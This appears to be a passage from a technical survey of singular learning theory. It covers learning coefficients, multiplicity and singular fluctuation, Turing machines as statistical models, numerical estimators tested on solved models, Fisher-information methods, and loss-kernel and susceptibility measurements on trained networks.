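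The learning coefficient is 4 whether the posterior covers one method or both equally, so the expected Bayes error on new data is 4/n in either case. The expected training error is −4/n with one method and about −4.35/n with both. A sampler that never crosses between the methods would not reveal this difference.

The larger value of ν indicates that another branch exists, but it cannot identify the method at a given parameter, because both local values are 4. The reachable functions can identify it. Near the parameters for the first method, which squares x² + y² and x² − y², the coefficients of x³y and xy³ in the second output sum to zero to first order, while near those for the second method their sum can change. Graziani uses this difference to prove that the function is a singular point.

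### Turing machines as parameters

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. For each current symbol and internal state, a table of rules specifies the symbol to write, the next state and whether to move left, stay or move right. Different tables can compute the same function, so Turing machines are a natural setting for testing whether geometry reflects the algorithm.

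Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, made these tables the parameters of a statistical model by replacing each entry with a probability distribution over possible entries. A universal machine simulates the table for a fixed number of steps and draws a new sample every time it reads an entry. The model's prediction is the distribution of the final state. An ordinary machine corresponds to a parameter at which every distribution puts all its probability on one entry.

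*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, revised September 2026) develops this model. For a machine with S symbols and Q states, the parameter space has SQ(S + Q) dimensions. Near an ordinary machine, each coordinate w_i is the probability of one misreading, such as "move left" for "move right" in one rule. The machine itself is at w = 0.

They replace K with the polynomial

H(w) = the average over inputs x of P(wrong answer on x)².

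Adding a small amount of noise to both the true and predicted outputs makes K comparable to H, so H gives the correct λ, m and Hessian rank.

### Error syndromes and influence functions

An error syndrome records which readings go wrong during a simulation and what the universal machine reads instead. The influence function g_i(x) counts the single-error syndromes of type i that change the answer on input x. The machine can read the same rule many times, so the count can exceed 1.

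To first order, the probability of a wrong answer on x is Σ g_i(x)w_i. Squaring this and averaging over inputs gives

∂²H/∂w_i∂w_j = 2 × the average over x of g_i(x)g_j(x).

The Hessian is therefore a matrix of uncentred correlations between the effects of different errors. Its rank is the number of linearly independent influence functions, so it has full rank only if no entry's influence function is a linear combination of the others'.

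Murfet and Troiani prove a similar formula for every higher Taylor coefficient of H, with counts of syndromes that contain several errors. These coefficients determine the Newton polyhedron, which gives an upper bound on λ.

This bound is exact at the code of an ordinary machine because error probabilities cannot be negative. Near w = 0, the probability of a wrong answer is a sum over harmful syndromes. Each term is a product of error probabilities times a factor close to 1, so the terms cannot cancel. H is therefore comparable to a sum of squared monomials, for which the Newton polyhedron gives the correct λ and m.

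We can restate the result without the polyhedron. We assign each type of error a nonnegative weight b_i so that the weights in every harmful combination add up to at least 1, counting an error twice if it occurs twice. Then λ is half the smallest possible total weight, and m is one more than the dimension of the set of weightings that attain this minimum. This is because error probabilities up to ε^(b_i/2) keep H of order ε, and this region has volume ε^(Σb_i/2).

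### Error correction and control flow

Suppose that a machine still gives the right answer after any C errors drawn from a set of J types. Murfet and Troiani prove that, if only these errors can occur,

λ ≤ J/(2(C + 1)).

A wrong answer requires at least C + 1 errors, so H vanishes to order 2(C + 1), and the bound follows. Tolerance to errors therefore tends to lower λ. The restriction to selected errors is necessary because no machine can correct an error in the last state it writes. Error-correction rules also add parameters, so the theorem does not imply that the modified machine has a smaller λ in the full space.

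The second example is a machine that sorts inputs into two classes and uses separate rules for each. An error in the rules for one class cannot affect inputs from the other, so the product g_i(x)g_j(x) is zero for every x when i and j belong to different sets of rules. The Hessian therefore has a block of zeros.

At an interior point of parameter space, a change of coordinates can remove such a block of zeros, so the block would not be an invariant. But an ordinary machine is at a corner, where every w_i is at its minimum of zero. A change of coordinates that preserves the set of valid parameters must send each face w_i = 0 to a face of the same form. To first order, it can therefore only permute and rescale the coordinates, which preserves the zeros up to relabelling. Hessians at corners thus contain more invariant information than their rank. Murfet and Troiani show that separate control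 paths produce the zeros, but do not show the converse.

### Two machines that detect the letter A

In the paper's most detailed example, a machine should accept a string of As and Bs if the string contains an A. Murfet and Troiani compare two machines, each with three symbols and two states, "reject" and "accept", so the parameter space has 30 dimensions. Both start in the reject state and move right past each B. When the first machine reads an A, it accepts and stays there. The second erases the A, accepts and keeps moving left. Clift and colleagues had found the second machine by sampling from a posterior.

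Murfet and Troiani run the simulation for two steps on the inputs A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB, with equal probabilities. For the first machine, they find that 24 of the 30 types of error never change the answer on their own. The other six give a Hessian of rank 4.

The paper compares the two machines in only one of the 30 directions, where both have H = w²/6 to leading order and λ = 1/2. It therefore contains no pair of programs with equal λ and different geometry, although its abstract states that different algorithms for one function can have different geometries.

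Applying their simulation rules to the second machine gives the last column of this table. Each entry lists the inputs on which a single error changes the answer.

| Error | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts on a blank | B | B |
| Fails to accept on A | BA | BA |
| Accepts on B | B, BA, BB (two ways) | B, BA, BB (two ways) |
| Stays on B instead of moving right | BA (two ways) | BA |
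| Moves left from B instead of right | BA | BA |
| Leaves the accept state in the second step | A, AB, AA | A, AB, AA |

Three of the errors affect only BA, the one input on which the machine must skip a B and then recognise an A. Their influence functions are multiples of one another, so the six errors give a Hessian of rank only 4. The two Hessians are identical after we rescale one coordinate and match the errors by row.

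A difference appears in combinations of errors. Each of the six errors in the table is harmful alone and needs weight 1. The remaining harmful combinations involve what the machine does after reading an A at the start of the string.

In the first machine, the pairs of errors that cause a wrong answer combine a bad rule for "B in the accept state" with either writing a B over the A or moving right. The remaining combinations contain a bad rule for "blank in the accept state" and two further errors. The smallest total weight is 8, attained only by giving weight 1 to each of the two bad rules, so λ = 4 and m = 1.

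In the second machine, the harmful combinations are:

- moving right after reading the A, with a bad rule for A or B in the accept state;
- staying in place and writing an A, with a bad rule for A in the accept state;
- staying in place and writing a B, with a bad rule for B in the accept state.

The smallest total is again 8, but now more than one weighting reaches it. We can give weight 1 to each of the two bad rules, or to each of the two wrong movements, or use any mixture of these two choices, so the optimal weightings form a line segment. Hence λ = 4 and m = 2.

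Two pieces of the solution set with the smallest codimension, 8, meet at the second machine, while only one such piece passes through the first. The two machines have the same λ and Hessian rank but differ in m. The posterior odds in favour of the second grow like log n. This agrees with Murfet and Troiani's remark that lower-order terms of the free energy may matter for programs.

The general bounds can be far from these values. For the 24 individually harmless errors of the first machine, the error-correction theorem gives λ ≤ 6, while the exact value is 1. The lower bound, half the Hessian rank, is 2, well below the full λ of 4. Two of the directions in which the Hessian vanishes would require negative error probabilities, so they add no volume at a corner.

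### Dependence on the encoding

The example shows that this geometry depends on the universal machine and the encoding as much as on the program. The universal machine compares the current symbol and state with each rule in turn, and the last match determines the next state. The values above use Murfet and Troiani's order of the rules. If we instead move the second machine's rule for "blank in the accept state" to the end of the list, that rule overrides an earlier false match unless a further error prevents it from matching.

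The six single errors remain harmful, but every other harmful combination now contains at least two wrong movements. Giving weight 1/2 to each kind of wrong movement is enough, so the total falls to 7 and λ falls to 7/2. The program and the function are unchanged, so a difference in λ or m is meaningful only for a fixed encoding.

Murfet and Troiani accept that the geometry depends on these choices. In their view, a program's internal structure is a property of the process that executes it, not of the table of rules alone. They imagine a universal machine that recognises part of a program and looks up the result instead of simulating it. The geometry then does not reflect the internal structure of the skipped part, because that part never runs.

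They suggest that some features may be partly independent of the universal machine, much as switching machines changes Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for an output, by at most a constant. They know of no theorem that proves this. They claim that at least one natural encoding relates program structure to geometry in a precise way, and they do not expect a generic encoding to do so.

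## Estimating the invariants where the answer is known

Most networks have no exact formula for λ, m or ν, so one has to estimate them numerically. Models whose exact values are known show how accurate the estimates are. Existing methods recover λ to within a few percent and ν in simple cases, but m is much harder to measure.

### The learning coefficient from tempered posteriors

A tempered posterior uses an inverse temperature β below 1, so it spreads over more of the region where K is small. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ and β is small enough that sampling noise in the data doesn't matter, βnK(w) follows a gamma distribution with shape λ, whose mean and variance are both λ.

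Each of these moments gives an estimator. Watanabe's earlier method uses the mean at two temperatures, so that the unknown loss at the true parameter cancels. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, uses the variance instead:

λ ≈ β² × the posterior variance of the total log-likelihood, with β = 1/log n.

This version needs only one temperature. Its random error is of order 1/√(log n), so it shrinks very slowly as n grows. If we know the true distribution, we can reduce this error by averaging estimates over many simulated datasets, but averaging doesn't remove any bias.

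Imai tested the estimators on a mixture of two normal distributions with free means and a free mixing weight. The true distribution was a single normal, for which λ = 0.75. Over 1,000 simulations, the variance estimator had a mean of 0.835 at n = 50 and 0.764 at n = 1,000. The standard deviation of a single estimate was about 0.14 at both sample sizes. Averaging the estimates from 100 datasets at n = 1,000 reduced the standard deviation to 0.013 and left the mean at 0.763. The two-temperature estimator performed about as well when the temperatures were far apart. When they were close together, its standard deviation was about 0.9 and some estimates were negative.

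Imai also tested the variance estimator on reduced-rank regression, for 15 combinations of fitted rank and true rank between 1 and 5. The exact values of λ ranged from 5.5 to 17.5, and the largest error was 0.35, where the estimate was 14.65 and the exact value was 15.

*Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2010) gives another way to estimate λ in simulations. At β = 1, the Bayes generalisation error and the leave-one-out cross-validation error add up to 2λ/n, because their leading random parts cancel. Watanabe fitted a network with three inputs, three tanh units and three outputs to data from a network with a single unit. Across 100 datasets with n = 200, the sum gave λ ≈ 5.6, compared with 9, which is half the number of parameters.

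### Sampling near one parameter

To estimate a local coefficient, Lau and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the samples close to the chosen parameter w*. They draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient steps on small batches of data. The estimate is nβ times the difference between the average sampled loss and the loss at w*.

The estimates depend on the step size, the penalty strength and how well the sampler explores the neighbourhood. *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) notes that on solved models they drift away from the global λ as the network gets wider, so it uses them to rank networks, not as exact values.

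Even a perfect sampler gives a biased estimate where m exceeds 1. We can calculate the bias for the network abx with K = a²b² and a uniform prior on the square where a and b run from −1 to 1. Ignoring sampling noise in the data and writing N = nβ, the normalising integral for large N is √(π/N) (log N + 1.96). Differentiating its logarithm gives

N × the average of K ≈ 1/2 − 1/(log N + 1.96).

At n = 10⁶ and β = 1/log n, N is about 72,000 and the estimate is 0.42. Near (1, 0), in a neighbourhood that excludes a = 0, the same procedure gives 0.50. The two parameters have the same λ, but in these estimates a difference in m would look like a difference in λ.

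### Why the multiplicity is hard to fit

In practice, it is almost impossible to separate the log n and log log n terms by fitting their coefficients to the free energy at several sample sizes. Between n = 10³ and n = 10⁶, log log n stays within 0.03 of a straight line in log n with slope 0.10. A solution with λ = 0.5 and m = 2 therefore has nearly the same free-energy curve as one with λ = 0.4 and m = 1, apart from a constant.

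The random part of the free energy is much larger than 0.03. If its standard deviation is 1, about 1,100 simulated datasets are needed at each sample size to reduce the standard error to 0.03.

The bias in λ suggests another approach, which is to look for an estimate that rises slowly with n, but estimates can also drift when m = 1. In the network abx, the estimate rises from 0.36 at n = 10³ to 0.42 at n = 10⁶. For K = a⁴b² on the same square, where m = 1, the slope of log V(ε) against log ε is 0.226 at ε = 10⁻³ and 0.246 at ε = 10⁻⁶, because the second term of the area formula is not yet negligible.

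Imai's results for reduced-rank regression give weak evidence of the effect. The exact values of λ match a model with six inputs and six outputs, so m = 2 whenever the fitted and true ranks have an odd sum. In those six cases, the estimates are too low by 0.23 on average, compared with 0.09 in the nine cases with m = 1. However, five of the nine are regular cases, where the fitted rank equals the true rank and the estimates are usually almost exact. Without them, the average shortfall for m = 1 is 0.16. Imai leaves estimating m to future work.

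### Singular fluctuation from posterior samples

To estimate ν, one computes the functional variance from posterior samples at β = 1, averages it over datasets and halves it.

Shirodkar tested this on the regression model y = a s^k + noise, where a is a fixed coefficient, s is the only parameter and the true value of s is zero. K then vanishes to order 2k. In the limit, ν depends on k but not on a, because changing a only rescales the prior by a constant factor. The predicted value of ν is 0.173 for k = 2 and 0.278 for k = 3. With 300 datasets at each sample size from 500 to 4,000, the estimates ranged from 0.167 to 0.178 for k = 2 and from 0.275 to 0.289 for k = 3.

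ν is larger for k = 3 than for k = 2, even though λ is smaller (1/6 instead of 1/4), because s³, unlike s², can take either sign.

In a second test, Shirodkar added a regular parameter b, so the model became y = b g(x) + s^k c(x) + noise. The contribution of s to ν matched the predicted value when g and c were distinct, but shrank as their correlation ρ increased. He concludes that b absorbs part of the fluctuation.

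This loss disappears in the limit at any fixed ρ below 1. If g and c have mean zero and unit variance, the new parameter b + ρs^k absorbs the part of c that is correlated with g. The remaining part is √(1 − ρ²) s^k times a function uncorrelated with g. This is the original one-parameter model with a smaller coefficient, which does not affect ν. The total therefore still approaches 1/2 plus the value for s alone, though more slowly when the correlation is high. Only exact alignment removes the contribution in the limit, and it also lowers λ.

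Poor sampling can also lower the estimate. At the origin of the network with mean output (ab₁, ab₂), a sampler that stays near one output direction would give about 0.50 instead of 0.70.

### The claim that singular fluctuation is a specific heat

In physics, the heat capacity at inverse temperature β is β² times the variance of the energy, which for a posterior corresponds to the total negative log-likelihood. Plummer claims, in the March 2026 revision, that ν is exactly half this variance at β = 1, and hence half the curvature of the free energy in β. As noted earlier, this ignores the covariances between data points. In a regular model that contains the truth, the variances at individual data points sum to d, while the variance of the total is d/2.

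For a Gaussian with unknown mean u and variance 1, the posterior variances of the per-point log-likelihoods add up to about 1. With a flat prior, the total log-likelihood is −n(u − x̄)²/2 plus a constant, where x̄ is the sample mean, and its posterior variance is 1/2. The total has a smaller variance because the covariances between the per-point log-likelihoods are negative on balance. The gradients of these log-likelihoods add up to zero at the best-fitting parameter, so first-order changes contribute to each per-point variance but cancel in the total.

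Watanabe's error formulas give the correct relation. Up to a term that does not depend on β, the expected total negative log-likelihood is λ/β − ν(β) for large n. The derivative of its posterior average with respect to β is minus its posterior variance. Assuming that we can exchange the large-n limit and the derivative,

expected variance of the total = λ/β² + dν/dβ.

Multiplying by β² gives a heat capacity of λ + β² dν/dβ, which is the learning coefficient λ plus a correction. Imai's estimator is the heat capacity at a temperature where the correction is negligible. Watanabe had already used the relation at β = 1 to analyse the deviance information criterion, a Bayesian score for comparing models.

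Watanabe shows that ν = d/2 at every β in a regular model that contains the truth, so the correction is zero. *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (Watanabe, 2009) extends the error formulas to regular models that do not contain the truth. In those models, the sum of the per-point variances changes with ν, while the variance of the total stays at d/2 for β = 1.

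Imai's mixture experiment is a numerical check in a singular model. The overall mean contributes 1/2 to the variance of the total, and the squared separation of the components contributes 1/4 plus its value of dν/dβ. Since ν for a squared parameter rises from 0.157 at β = 1/2 to 0.193 at β = 2, this derivative is about 0.026 at β = 1. The predicted variance is therefore 0.78, and Imai measured 0.786 at n = 1,000. Plummer's identity would give 2ν, about 1.35.

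| Model, at β = 1 | λ | Sum of per-point variances | Variance of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, d parameters, contains the truth | d/2 | d | d/2 |
| Mixture of two normals; truth is one normal | 0.75 | 1.35 (calculated) | 0.79 (measured) |
| Three tanh units; truth is one unit | 5.6 (estimated) | 15.8 (measured) | 9.3 (measured) |

The last row comes from the average errors and criteria in Watanabe's tanh experiment. There too, the two variances are far from equal.

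### What Plummer's experiments still show

Plummer ran two experiments, each with 200 data points and seven inverse temperatures from 0.25 to 2. The first fitted a two-component Gaussian mixture to data from an equal mixture with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1. The second fitted a rank-2 regression with eight inputs and six outputs to data from a rank-2 matrix.

In both experiments, the estimate of ν fell smoothly as β increased. In the mixture, the posterior variance of the fraction of points assigned to one component also fell. In the regression, so did the variances of the matrix's norm and of its effective rank, a smooth measure of how many singular values matter. Plummer reads these declines as evidence that ν measures how the posterior reorganises with temperature.

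They are weak evidence for that reading, because both true distributions are regular apart from symmetries. The mixture has two distinct components, so its only ambiguity is which component gets which label. In the regression, the fitted rank equals the true rank, so every solution is a regular point. The limiting ν is therefore 3/2 for the mixture at every temperature and 12.5 for the regression at every temperature, of which 1/2 comes from the unknown noise level.

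Posterior variances of smooth quantities shrink roughly like 1/β even in regular models, which is enough to produce parallel declines, but the estimate of ν should not fall in the limit. Plummer's stated formula multiplies the sum of per-point variances by β²/2, whereas Watanabe's definition uses β/2. With β²/2, the estimate for a regular model would rise in proportion to β. The observed fall must come from the finite sample or from a different scaling of the plotted values. Finite-sample effects are plausible in the mixture because the two means are only two standard deviations apart and a posterior at β = 0.25 behaves roughly as if it had 50 data points.

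Plummer also compared the gap between test and training loss with 2ν/n in the mixture experiment, averaging over 20 datasets, and the two agreed within Monte Carlo error. The incorrect identity does not affect this result, as long as ν is estimated from the per-point variances. The variance of the total would predict only about half the gap in a regular model. The experiments therefore support using the functional variance to predict the gap, but not interpreting ν as a specific heat.

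### The order of vanishing from the Fisher information

Shirodkar's two papers, from June and July 2026, estimate λ without sampling a posterior. The method in the June paper, *Dead Directions*, starts at a solution w₀ and moves a distance t along a straight line in direction u. Suppose that K = ct^(2k) to leading order. Shirodkar proves that the Fisher information in direction u is then

2ck² t^(2(k−1))

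to leading order. A plot of its logarithm against log t has slope 2(k − 1), which gives k.

The proof expands the log-likelihood ratio of each data point in powers of t. If K vanishes to order 2k, the expansion begins with a term a(x)t^k, since any lower-order term would make K larger. K is then t^(2k) times half the average of a(x)². Differentiating the log-likelihood gives k a(x)t^(k−1), and the mean square of this derivative is the Fisher information.

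For example, a Gaussian with mean t² and variance 1 has K = t⁴/2 when the true mean is zero. Its Fisher information is 4t², so the slope is 2 and k = 2. The second derivative of K is 6t², which has the same exponent but a different coefficient, because the Fisher information and the Hessian of K agree only on the solution set.

Shirodkar calls a direction dead if the Fisher information along it tends to zero as t does. If there is one dead direction of order k and K grows quadratically in r other directions, then under his conditions

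λ = r/2 + 1/(2k).

This is the same value as in Kurumadani's formula for semi-regular models.

One of the conditions is that the leading effect a(x) is not a combination of the first-order effects of the other parameters. Without this condition, the estimate of λ can be too high. In the model with mean x + y², the solution set is the smooth curve x = −y², and λ is 1/2. Moving along y from the origin gives K = t⁴/2 and a Fisher information of 4t², which wrongly suggests k = 2 and λ = 1/2 + 1/4. This happens because the straight line along y leaves the curve, and changing x could have cancelled the effect of y.

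The mistake in this example is visible in the full Fisher matrix, whose smallest eigenvalue is exactly zero. In the July paper, Shirodkar uses a related test for curved symmetries of a network. Moving along the tangent to such a symmetry can also produce a slope of 2, but the Fisher information in that direction is orders of magnitude smaller than in ordinary directions.

### Assembling λ and m at crossings

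The order along a single line does not determine λ where several parts of the solution set meet. For the network abx, K is proportional to t⁴ along the line a = b = t, so k = 2 and 1/(2k) = 1/4, although λ = 1/2. For a chain of L weights, the line where all weights are equal gives 1/(2L), while λ remains 1/2.

Shirodkar therefore measures the order in several directions and checks whether they interact. Suppose a network's output is a²b, as in the example with K = a⁴b². At a point near the origin, the Fisher information is 4a²b² in direction a and a⁴ in direction b. As a function of a, the first expression gives order 2. The second does not depend on b and gives order 1. The first also tends to zero as b does, and the second as a does, which indicates a crossing.

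The rule for normal crossings then gives λ = 1/4 and m = 1, which agrees with direct integration. If the output were the pair (a², b), changing one parameter would not affect the Fisher information of the other. The two parameters' contributions to λ would then add, giving λ = 1/4 + 1/2.

Shirodkar tested these rules on 12 solved cases, including normal crossings, sums of independent terms, combinations of the two, and chains of two to five single weights. The assembled λ and m matched the exact values to machine precision.

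He also tested how well he could measure k on structures whose order was already known. Near a hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, scaling both sets of weights together gives k = 2 for GELU, 3 for squared ReLU and 4 for cubed ReLU, and his measurements matched these values. For trained linear networks of depth 3, 4 and 5, in which one mode of the weight product had collapsed to zero, the estimates were 3.00, 4.02 and 5.07.

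### Where the Fisher method fails

The rules fail for linear networks with wider layers. Their solution sets cross along directions that mix many weights, so measurements along individual weights miss the crossings. With two layers, the assembled λ equals half the number of parameters. For the 2-2-2 network that would be 4, but the exact value at zero is 3/2. With three layers, the method instead wrongly groups all the weights into one crossing and returns 1/2.

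In these cases, Shirodkar bounds λ from below using the order along a generic line and from above using the Newton polyhedron. For the 2-2-2 network, K has order 4 at the origin, so the bounds are 1/4 and 2. His exact method, which first removes the rotation, works only for networks with at most three layers.

Counting directions is also an unreliable way to find m. Shirodkar assigns multiplicity n − 1 to n hidden units with identical weights, because there are n − 1 independent ways to move their incoming weights apart. If the units have one input and their incoming weights shift by δ₁, …, δ_n with total zero, the output changes, to leading order, by a multiple of δ₁² + … + δ_n². K grows as the square of this change, so the region where K < ε is approximately a ball with volume proportional to ε^((n−1)/4). The volume has no logarithmic factor, so these directions give m = 1 however many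 units coincide. The number of directions equals m only if they form a normal crossing and all have the same order.

The method must also start with a suitable direction, since a random one usually looks regular. Any small component of lower order in the chosen direction dominates close to the solution, so Shirodkar fits the slope over an intermediate range of t, where a single power law describes the data well.

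A good fit can still give the wrong order. The theorem requires the Fisher information under the model's own distribution, but training code usually computes gradients from the observed labels. Those gradients contain the model's remaining error as a factor. If that error shrinks as a power of t, the plot can be perfectly straight but have the wrong slope. Shirodkar avoids this by drawing new labels from the model and choosing t directly instead of following a training run.

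## Measurements on trained networks

In solved models, one can simulate hundreds of datasets to estimate m or ν, but a trained network usually comes with one dataset and one set of weights. Researchers have therefore measured quantities they can estimate from a single network, including how the losses on different inputs vary together near the trained weights, and how the estimated λ changes when only some weights vary or when the data change.

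### The loss kernel

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, sample parameters near a trained parameter w* and record the loss ℓ_x(w) on each input x. The loss kernel is the matrix of covariances

C(x, x′) = Cov_w[ℓ_x(w), ℓ_x′(w)].

The samples come from a tempered posterior with a Gaussian penalty on the distance from w*, as in Lau and colleagues' estimator of local λ. A large entry means the same weight changes affect the losses on both inputs.

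The kernel's diagonal entries for the training data add up to the functional variance behind ν, but this sum doesn't show which inputs depend on the same weights. For example, suppose two models each have weights a and b and four equally frequent inputs. In model P, a is the output on inputs 1 and 2, and b on inputs 3 and 4. In model Q, a is the output on inputs 1 and 3, and b on inputs 2 and 4. If the true outputs are zero and the noise has variance 1, both models have K = (a² + b²)/4, so both have λ = 1, m = 1 and ν = 1. But the losses on inputs 1 and 2 vary together in P and independently in Q, so the kernel distinguishes the models, although λ, m and ν do not.

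Adam and colleagues prove that the covariance between two inputs is zero if the network handles them with disjoint sets of weights and the total loss splits accordingly. They tested this prediction on a two-layer transformer trained to perfect accuracy on addition and division modulo 97, with separate input symbols for the two tasks. In a sample of 10,000 inputs, covariances between the tasks were narrowly concentrated around zero, while those within each task were much larger. A two-dimensional map of the correlations showed one cluster for addition, one for division, and a small third one for divisions of zero. They did not establish whether the two tasks used disjoint weights, so the result is consistent with the theorem but does not fully test it.

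They also applied the kernel to Inception-v1, an image classifier, using 10,000 ImageNet validation images. Strongly correlated images often shared a colour, texture, shape or subject. The map separated animals from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between, and grouped dogs, birds and insects within the animals. An untrained network showed no such structure. The broad groups appeared earlier in training than the finer ones.

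Both experiments compare inputs within one network, not two solutions with equal loss and equal λ. The kernel is also not strictly an invariant, because the Gaussian penalty depends on the coordinates. Suppose a network's outputs on two inputs are w₁ and w₂, each loss is the squared output, and w* = 0. The losses are then uncorrelated. If we instead choose coordinates in which the outputs are w₁ and w₁ + w₂, a penalty as strong as the data term gives the losses a correlation of 1/6, although the set of possible outputs is the same. Adam and colleagues hope that someone can define a coordinate-independent version for infinite data.

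### Restricting the weights or the data

One can also replace the single λ with a profile of values, one for each component of the network. Wang and Murfet freeze every weight outside a chosen component, such as one attention head, and measure how much the loss rises on average as the component's weights vary. Multiplied by nβ, this average estimates the component's restricted learning coefficient, which is the λ of K as a function of the component's weights alone.

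We can calculate the profile by hand for the 2-2-2 linear network when the true function is zero. If only A varies, K is comparable to the squared size of B dA, which has 2 × rank B independent entries, so the restricted coefficient is the rank of B. If only B varies, the coefficient is the rank of A.

| (rank A, rank B) | Full λ | λ with only A varying | λ with only B varying |
|---|---|---|---|
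| (0,0) | 3/2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 3/2 | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 3/2 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 3/2 | 1 | 1 |

The profile distinguishes all four patterns, including (1,0) and (0,1), which no invariant of K can tell apart. It does so by using the division of the weights into layers, which K does not contain. The restricted coefficients are therefore invariant only under coordinate changes that keep the weights of A and B separate.

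Restricting the data avoids this problem. If we compute K from a fixed subset of the inputs, its λ is invariant under every smooth change of parameters. In the example with four inputs, using only inputs 1 and 2 gives λ = 1/2 for model P, where only a affects K, and λ = 1 for model Q, where both weights do.

### Susceptibilities and patterning

A susceptibility measures how a posterior average responds to a small change in the data. For a component C and an input x, Wang and Murfet define it as

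χ_C(x) = −Cov_w[φ_C(w), ℓ_x(w) − L(w)],

where φ_C is the rise in the loss when only C varies. A positive value means that giving x more weight in the data raises the component's average excess loss. With one row for each component and one column for each input, these numbers form a matrix χ.

When the component is the whole network, the susceptibility χ(x) can be computed from the loss kernel. The loss L is the average of the ℓ_x, so χ(x) is the average of all the kernel's entries minus the average of the row for x.

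*Patterning* uses the matrix χ to choose how to reweight the data. If a small change dh in the weighting changes the averages by χ dh, then multiplying a desired change in the averages by the pseudo-inverse of χ gives the smallest reweighting that produces it.

Wang and Murfet tried this on a language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads in two layers. They targeted the induction circuit, a group of heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The second principal component of the susceptibility matrix links this circuit to repeated phrases in the text. They multiplied the training weight of the tokens most strongly linked to it by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four networks at each setting.

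When the tokens that induction helps predict had weight 0 in the loss, induction heads almost never formed, and the susceptibilities for repeated phrases were about a tenth of their usual size. With weights 2 and 4, the induction circuit formed earlier. Networks trained normally had one or two induction heads, while those with weight 4 often had three. The more informative result is that susceptibilities identified these tokens, since a network is expected not to learn induction when the loss omits them. The networks had different training objectives, so the experiment did not compare solutions of equal loss or equal λ.

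The bracket experiment described earlier comes closer to such a comparison, because its two kinds of solution have equal training accuracy. To choose the extra strings, Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks and looked for strings that affected the two kinds of solution differently. The strings that raised λ for nesting were properly nested except for two surplus closing brackets. Those meant to raise λ for counting had nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and a mostly negative running total. Retraining with the second set raised mean accuracy on the omitted strings to 0.497.

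However, the method worked by changing the difference between the two λ values, so it provides no evidence about solutions whose λ stays equal. The measured changes also cannot all be changes in the exact λ. If a network fits every string perfectly, K is an average of nonnegative terms, one for each string. Reweighting the existing strings changes K by at most a constant factor, which leaves λ unchanged, and adding strings cannot lower λ. The second set still lowered the estimates, so that drop must come from how steeply the loss rises at the scale of the sampling, or from the imperfect fit of real networks.

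### Networks that add modulo p

Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, compared networks that generalise with networks that memorise. They trained networks with one hidden layer to add two numbers modulo p. Such networks generalise by placing the numbers on circles, one for each of several frequencies, with a separate circuit for each circle. To obtain pure memorisation, they replaced addition with a random commutative operation, which has no rule to discover.

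The estimated λ was close to 8p for addition, twice the predicted value for a single circuit. For the random operation, it was about 0.8p² plus a constant for p up to 25, where 0.8 is the fraction of the pairs used for training. At p = 23, these formulas give 184 for addition and 423 plus the constant for the random operation. For larger p, the quadratic fit worsened, probably because the networks were too small to memorise all the pairs.

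Both kinds of network reached a training loss near zero, but they had learned different tasks and their λ values were far apart. Cullen and colleagues instead followed networks that first memorised and then generalised on the same addition data. They used p = 53, 1,024 hidden units with a squaring activation, and 100 random seeds. The estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on new pairs increased sharply and training accuracy hardly changed.

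The trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, rose and fell together with λ until the network generalised, then began to rise again while λ kept falling. At that stage, the two measures distinguish states of the network that have the same accuracy. But the trace depends on the choice of coordinates, and λ was also changing.

The formulas that Cullen and colleagues derive do not explain the fall in λ. For these networks, the formulas give a value between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorising solution and about 80,900 for the generalising solution, which is the opposite of the measured order. The memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen, so it counts only variations in the output layer, while the generalising formula counts variations in both layers.

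In a footnote to *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), Lakkapragada reports another reversal but does not show the data. On a sine-wave regression task, a wide ReLU network that memorised had a smaller estimated λ than a linear model that generalised. A small λ is therefore not a reliable sign of generalisation across architectures.

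Panickssery and Vaintrob report the closest case to equal λ, as a less prominent result. At p = 53, their trained networks contained between 4 and 7 circuits, but the estimates of λ were within about 10% of one another. They counted the circuits by inspecting the learned circles, not from the geometry of the loss.

The proposed explanation is that the solution set contains c subspaces, one for each circuit, which cross in general position. If a single circuit is enough to solve the task, K behaves like the product of the squared distances to these subspaces. When the subspaces have equal dimension, the product rule gives the same λ as for one subspace, but the multiplicity m would equal c, the number of circuits.

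Panickssery and Vaintrob suggest the factor of two in their estimate might mean that a solution needs at least two circuits. They state that λ at the crossing still equals its value on the individual components. However, the normal-crossing calculation for their formula gives m = 1 and a λ proportional to c/(c − 1), which falls by an eighth as c increases from 4 to 7.

The measurements cannot distinguish between these possibilities. A spread of 10% around 8p is about 42 units of λ, while changing m from 4 to 7 would shift the estimate by only about 0.5, to leading order, at this sample size and the usual temperature. The networks also had a much lower loss than this picture of interchangeable circuits predicts.

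### Are trained networks singular at realistic sample sizes?

The exact invariants describe K in the limit of infinite data. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, an essay on singular learning theory, argues that networks of realistic size never get close to this limit. Its example is a network with one input, 128 tanh units and no biases, where the true function is zero. For Gaussian inputs, the squared error is the sum of the output's squared coefficients in a basis of Hermite polynomials.

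For typical weights, the squared coefficient of the kth polynomial shrinks roughly exponentially in √k. A coefficient whose square is far below 1/n has almost no effect on a posterior based on n data points. The number of coefficients that matter therefore grows only like (log n)², and the estimated λ is at most about half that number. In the essay's sampling experiment, the estimate grew in proportion to (log n)², whereas the exact theory predicts a constant for large n.

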